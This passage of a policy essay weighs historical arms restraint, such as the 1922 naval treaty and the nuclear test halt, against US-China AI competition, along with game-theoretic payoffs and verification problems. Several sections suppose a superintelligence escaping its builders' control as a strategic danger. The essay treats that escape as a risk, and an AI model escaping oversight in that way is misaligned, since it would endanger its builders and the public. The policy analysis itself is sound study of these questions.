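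The bias toward American cases matters less because the United States also leads in AI, so its past conduct is the most relevant guide to what it might do. But much of that conduct depended on Congress, which refused money for missile defence and stopped anti-satellite tests against a president's wishes. The cases are little help in predicting whether a Chinese government that took the lead would hold back, and most of their evidence about how a rival responds comes from the Soviet Union.

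Such lists often omit two cases, one that counts against the sceptical claim and one that supports it.

### Battleships, 1922–1936

In 1921 naval officers generally regarded the battleship as the decisive weapon at sea. Britain had the largest fleet, but the United States was building so many modern ships that it would soon have overtaken the British, and neither Britain nor Japan could easily afford to keep up. On 12 November the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships (845,740 tons in total), including 15 still under construction.

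The treaty that five countries signed in February 1922 limited each navy's total tonnage of capital ships.

| Country | Capital ships allowed, in tons | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the five countries agreed to build no capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions. A second treaty in 1930 extended the halt to the end of 1936. The United States did not start building another battleship until 1937.

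The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best counterexample to the sceptical claim. The United States gave up a lead it was about to gain in the most important naval weapon of the time, and it had no substitute that most admirals would have accepted. It turned two unfinished battle cruisers into aircraft carriers, which later proved more useful than battleships, but few officers expected that in 1922. Navies also competed in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit.

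A sceptic can fairly answer that the United States limited its battleships without giving them up. It kept a fleet as large as any other, while Japan had to accept a smaller one. American codebreakers had read Japan's instructions to its delegates and knew Japan would settle for 60 per cent of American tonnage if pressed. Congress was also reluctant to pay for the full building programme, so the lead Hughes traded away might never have existed.

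Japan accepted the unequal limit because it expected to do worse in an open race. In return, Hughes also promised that the United States would not build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits ended two years later.

The nearest AI equivalent to a limit on battleship tonnage would be a limit on computing power, since battleships and computing hardware are both physical, expensive and slow to build. China might accept a smaller share than the United States if it expected to fall further behind without a deal. But in 1922 all the main navies knew how to build a battleship and differed mostly in how many they could afford. A country with less computing power could still gain on its rival by finding better algorithms, so an agreed ratio of computing power would be much less stable than a ratio of tonnage.

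### Nuclear explosions since 1992

The United States conducted its last nuclear test in Nevada on 23 September 1992. By its own count, it had carried out 1,054 tests since 1945, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union. China had carried out 45 by the time it stopped in July 1996.

Congress started the halt, over President George H. W. Bush's objections. The law he signed that October suspended tests for nine months, allowed no more than 15 in the following years, and banned them after September 1996 unless another country tested. President Clinton extended the suspension and conducted none of the 15 permitted tests. In 1996 he signed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, but the Senate rejected it three years later. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which lifted the legal ban, but the United States did not resume testing.

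The United States could stop nuclear testing because it developed a substitute for the tests. Its weapons laboratories simulate explosions on supercomputers, using data from the earlier tests. They also study fusion with 192 powerful lasers and conduct experiments on plutonium that stop short of a chain reaction. The United States had the most test data and gave up the least by stopping, so this case supports the sceptical reading. The Soviet Union had stopped first, carrying out its last test in October 1990 and declaring a moratorium a year later. But the United States kept to its own halt while China and France tested several more times, until 1996, and it does not seem to have suffered for it.

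The halt had lasted 33 years when President Trump announced on 30 October 2025 that he had ordered the military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests then planned would not involve nuclear explosions. The halt therefore stayed in place for the time being, but Trump's announcement showed how easily a president could end restraint that rests only on policy.

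A comparable halt in AI would stop the largest training runs and let researchers continue smaller experiments. Those experiments would be a hedge for the United States, but they would also allow either country to keep improving its algorithms during the halt.

### Danger to the country that builds it

Governments that built hydrogen bombs had little reason to fear losing control of them, but a government that builds a highly capable AI might. This difference strengthens the case for restraint, because a leader that stops avoids a danger to itself even if its rival does nothing in return.

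Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project scientists considered a theoretical danger of this kind, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton said later that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to take a real chance of ending humanity. The scientists went ahead because their calculations showed that ignition was not a realistic danger. AI researchers have no calculation that could settle their question in the same way.

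Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the danger of losing control of a superintelligence gives countries a reason to cooperate. People who want the United States to race often assume that superintelligence would defeat any army. If so, Katzke and Futerman reply, a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. They call the result a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country prefers to race whatever the other does.

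Their illustrative payoffs, arranged as their argument requires, give each country 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and a country that holds back alone gets 0. If $q$ is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

$$10q \ge 2q + (1-q), \quad\text{or}\quad q \ge \tfrac{1}{9}$$

A country would therefore need only about 11 per cent confidence in its rival. This result depends heavily on the payoff of 10. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the required confidence would be 50 per cent. If racing alone were worth more than mutual restraint, no amount of confidence would be enough. This is the case in Gan's model, where a successful secret advance is worth 3.2 and a mutual pause 2.5. The disagreement is about whether a country that wins the race alone would be safe.

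Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which the danger of losing control does not lead to restraint. Suppose the United States thinks a superintelligence it built would have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building one if the United States does not. If American leaders consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of their own, they will build it. A treaty that reduced the Chinese chance to 5 per cent would reverse the decision, as would a belief that the American AI was 30 per cent likely to escape. The danger to the builder is therefore a strong reason for restraint only if leaders believe it is larger than the danger from the rival.

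### Commercial value and private ownership

Giving up a weapon usually saves money. The naval treaty and the ABM Treaty both spared governments programmes their legislatures did not want to fund. Slowing AI would cost companies and investors a great deal, and Trump has made his support for safety rules depend on avoiding such losses. This difference makes restraint less likely with AI.

*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes three civilian examples of societies giving up large economic gains. Geoengineering, which would cool the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, might bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most research. Many countries have restricted nuclear power, sometimes at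 a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year. During the Covid pandemic, trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first such trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

Korzekwa thinks that social norms and regulation explain much of this caution. Regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. But he questions how tempting the technologies were, because most of their benefits would have gone to the public and not to the companies that developed them. AI companies expect to capture much more of the value they create. None of the three cases involved a military rival either, so they are evidence about whether people will forgo profit, but provide little evidence about whether they will hold back when they fear a rival.

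Private ownership also makes the government's task harder. Nixon could order the Army to destroy its own biological weapons, but a president who wanted to slow AI would have to restrain several companies, probably with a new law. Maas lists features that have helped unilateral restraint in the past, including strong ownership by a single institution, public aversion, and long development with an uncertain payoff and no profitable products along the way. He finds all three weaker or absent in AI.

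Private firms have opposed arms limits before. Several American shipbuilders paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to attend the 1927 naval conference in Geneva and work against an agreement on cruisers. The conference failed mainly because Britain and the United States disagreed about cruisers, so his influence was probably small. However, AI companies have far more money and political access than those shipbuilders had.

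### How quickly a rival can copy the leader

The Soviet Union needed four years to copy the atomic bomb, even with spies and the Smyth Report, because it had to build mines, reactors and factories. A trained AI model is a file, so someone who steals it can run it at once on suitable computers. A rival can also learn from a model's answers without stealing anything.

When rivals can copy a technology quickly, the leading country has less of a lead to give up. Hatz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studied the early nuclear programmes, drew this lesson from Soviet espionage. Ord thinks even security like that at wartime Los Alamos would leave AI rivals close behind, so researchers should not put off safety work until just before they build a very powerful system.

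But copying also reduces what the leader loses by slowing down. In Gan's model, a rival that has less to copy slows down too. So the overall effect of this difference on unilateral restraint is uncertain. The effect on treaties is worse, because no agreement can recall a dangerous model once a developer has released it to the public.

### Disagreement about the risk

After Hiroshima, governments knew that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. Experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and Hatz finds that many of the reviewed works treat this disagreement as an obstacle to an international body for AI. An official who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 1 per cent will make a different choice from one who puts it at 30 per cent, even if both accept Katzke and Futerman's reasoning.

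In the American cases, agreement that a weapon had little military value mattered more than alarm about it. Nixon's agencies mostly agreed that biological weapons had little military use, and he gave them up. Truman's advisers were extremely alarmed by the hydrogen bomb but could not agree about its military value, and he went ahead with it. Officials in Washington now agree that AI is valuable but disagree about whether it is dangerous, which is about the least favourable combination for restraint.

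An accident could change that. Korzekwa notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima and that such events can shape opinion for decades, although it is hard to predict what people will conclude from them. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a warning of this kind, but it has not led the US government to limit what companies may build.

### Telling a forbidden project from a permitted one

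Katzke and Futerman use a theory by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to judge whether countries could verify a limit on AI. Almost every military technology has some civilian use, so that alone can't explain why states manage to limit some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe look instead at how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian versions, and how widely armies and economies use the technology. Inspectors need more access when the versions look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

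They tested this on 24 technologies. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 episodes in all.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles after 1970. Few obstacles to agreement. | 16 episodes, including warships. States relied on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 episodes, including the production of nuclear material. Intrusive inspections were sometimes acceptable. | 5 episodes, including cyber weapons, drones and satellites after 1970. Almost no agreements. |

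Long-range missiles show how the first question matters. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze, but Soviet missiles used the same boosters and launch sites as the space programme, so the United States wanted inspectors. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in underground silos and looked different from space rockets, so the two countries could limit them without inspectors. Satellites were easy to classify in the 1960s but became harder to classify later, because newer spacecraft could both repair and attack other satellites, and armies and businesses came to depend on satellites for many tasks.

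Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be among the technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They suggest that states should limit behaviour instead of capabilities, although a state can then respond only after the harm has occurred. Their prediction goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because their sample leaves out technologies such as electricity that improve weapons without being weapons. AI arguably belongs with those. No treaty has limited such technologies, but states have had little to gain from limiting them. The lack of treaties therefore doesn't show that a limit on dangerous AI would be impossible to verify.

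Katzke and Futerman accept the gloomy prediction for AI in general but not for superintelligence. They argue that a project to build it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see, and that a system that does not exist yet cannot be part of the economy. Inspectors would learn few military secrets if governments kept the training computers apart from those that run military AI. They admit this could fail if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

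Their argument is reasonable for the buildings but weaker for what happens inside them. Leading companies sell the kinds of models they develop in their largest training runs, and also use them for their own research, so an inspector would have to tell a forbidden step towards superintelligence from work on the next commercial product. Korzekwa similarly points out that it is hard to tell a data centre that trains an AI from one that updates a search engine.

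Governments might be able to make the difference easier to see, as happened by accident with missiles. Hatz cites one work for this lesson, drawn from a later missile treaty, and another for the view that verification could be manageable if it focused on chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a full draft treaty and several methods for finding existing AI chips. The difficulty of verification is still a reason to expect less from an AI treaty than from the ABM Treaty, but it doesn't prevent a leader from slowing down alone.

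### A promise not to attack is different from a slowdown

Most of the historical cases do not cover the kind of restraint that Patell and Guest propose, a believable promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Patell and Guest distinguish such a promise from holding back development and from trying to keep a balance of AI capabilities between countries.

A promise not to attack and a slowdown address different dangers. A slowdown gives researchers more time to make AI safe, and it lets the rival partly catch up, so the rival has less need to trust the leader. The promise adds no time for safety research, but is meant to keep a frightened rival from starting a war before the United States gets too far ahead. The United States could keep such a promise and still develop AI as fast as possible, or slow down for a year without promising anything.

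Patell and Guest look for ways to punish breaking the promise or make breaking it impossible. In one of their more speculative proposals, the United States would place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. They warn that placing enough chips abroad to deter an attack might be politically impossible, that losing a smaller number might seem trivial to a country that AI had made much richer, and that an aggressive United States might take the chips back by force.

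They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which would make an attack very difficult instead of merely expensive. The American promise not to fortify the Philippines and Guam worked a little like this. Without strong bases there, the American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan, and Japan could see whether the United States was building them. An AI equivalent would have to ensure that American models, and any weapons developed using them, could not be used for such an attack. Patell and Guest acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, or how to prove to a rival that it has been done.

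The closest precedent for the promise Patell and Guest have in mind is the atomic monopoly, when the United States could have attacked the Soviet Union and did not. In the later cases, the leader faced a rival that could destroy its cities. AI might remove that threat, which is the power shift they describe. Even the monopoly is a doubtful guide. The United States held back partly because it had few bombs and did not know where most Soviet targets were, and an AI powerful enough to give one country a decisive advantage would probably help it solve both problems.
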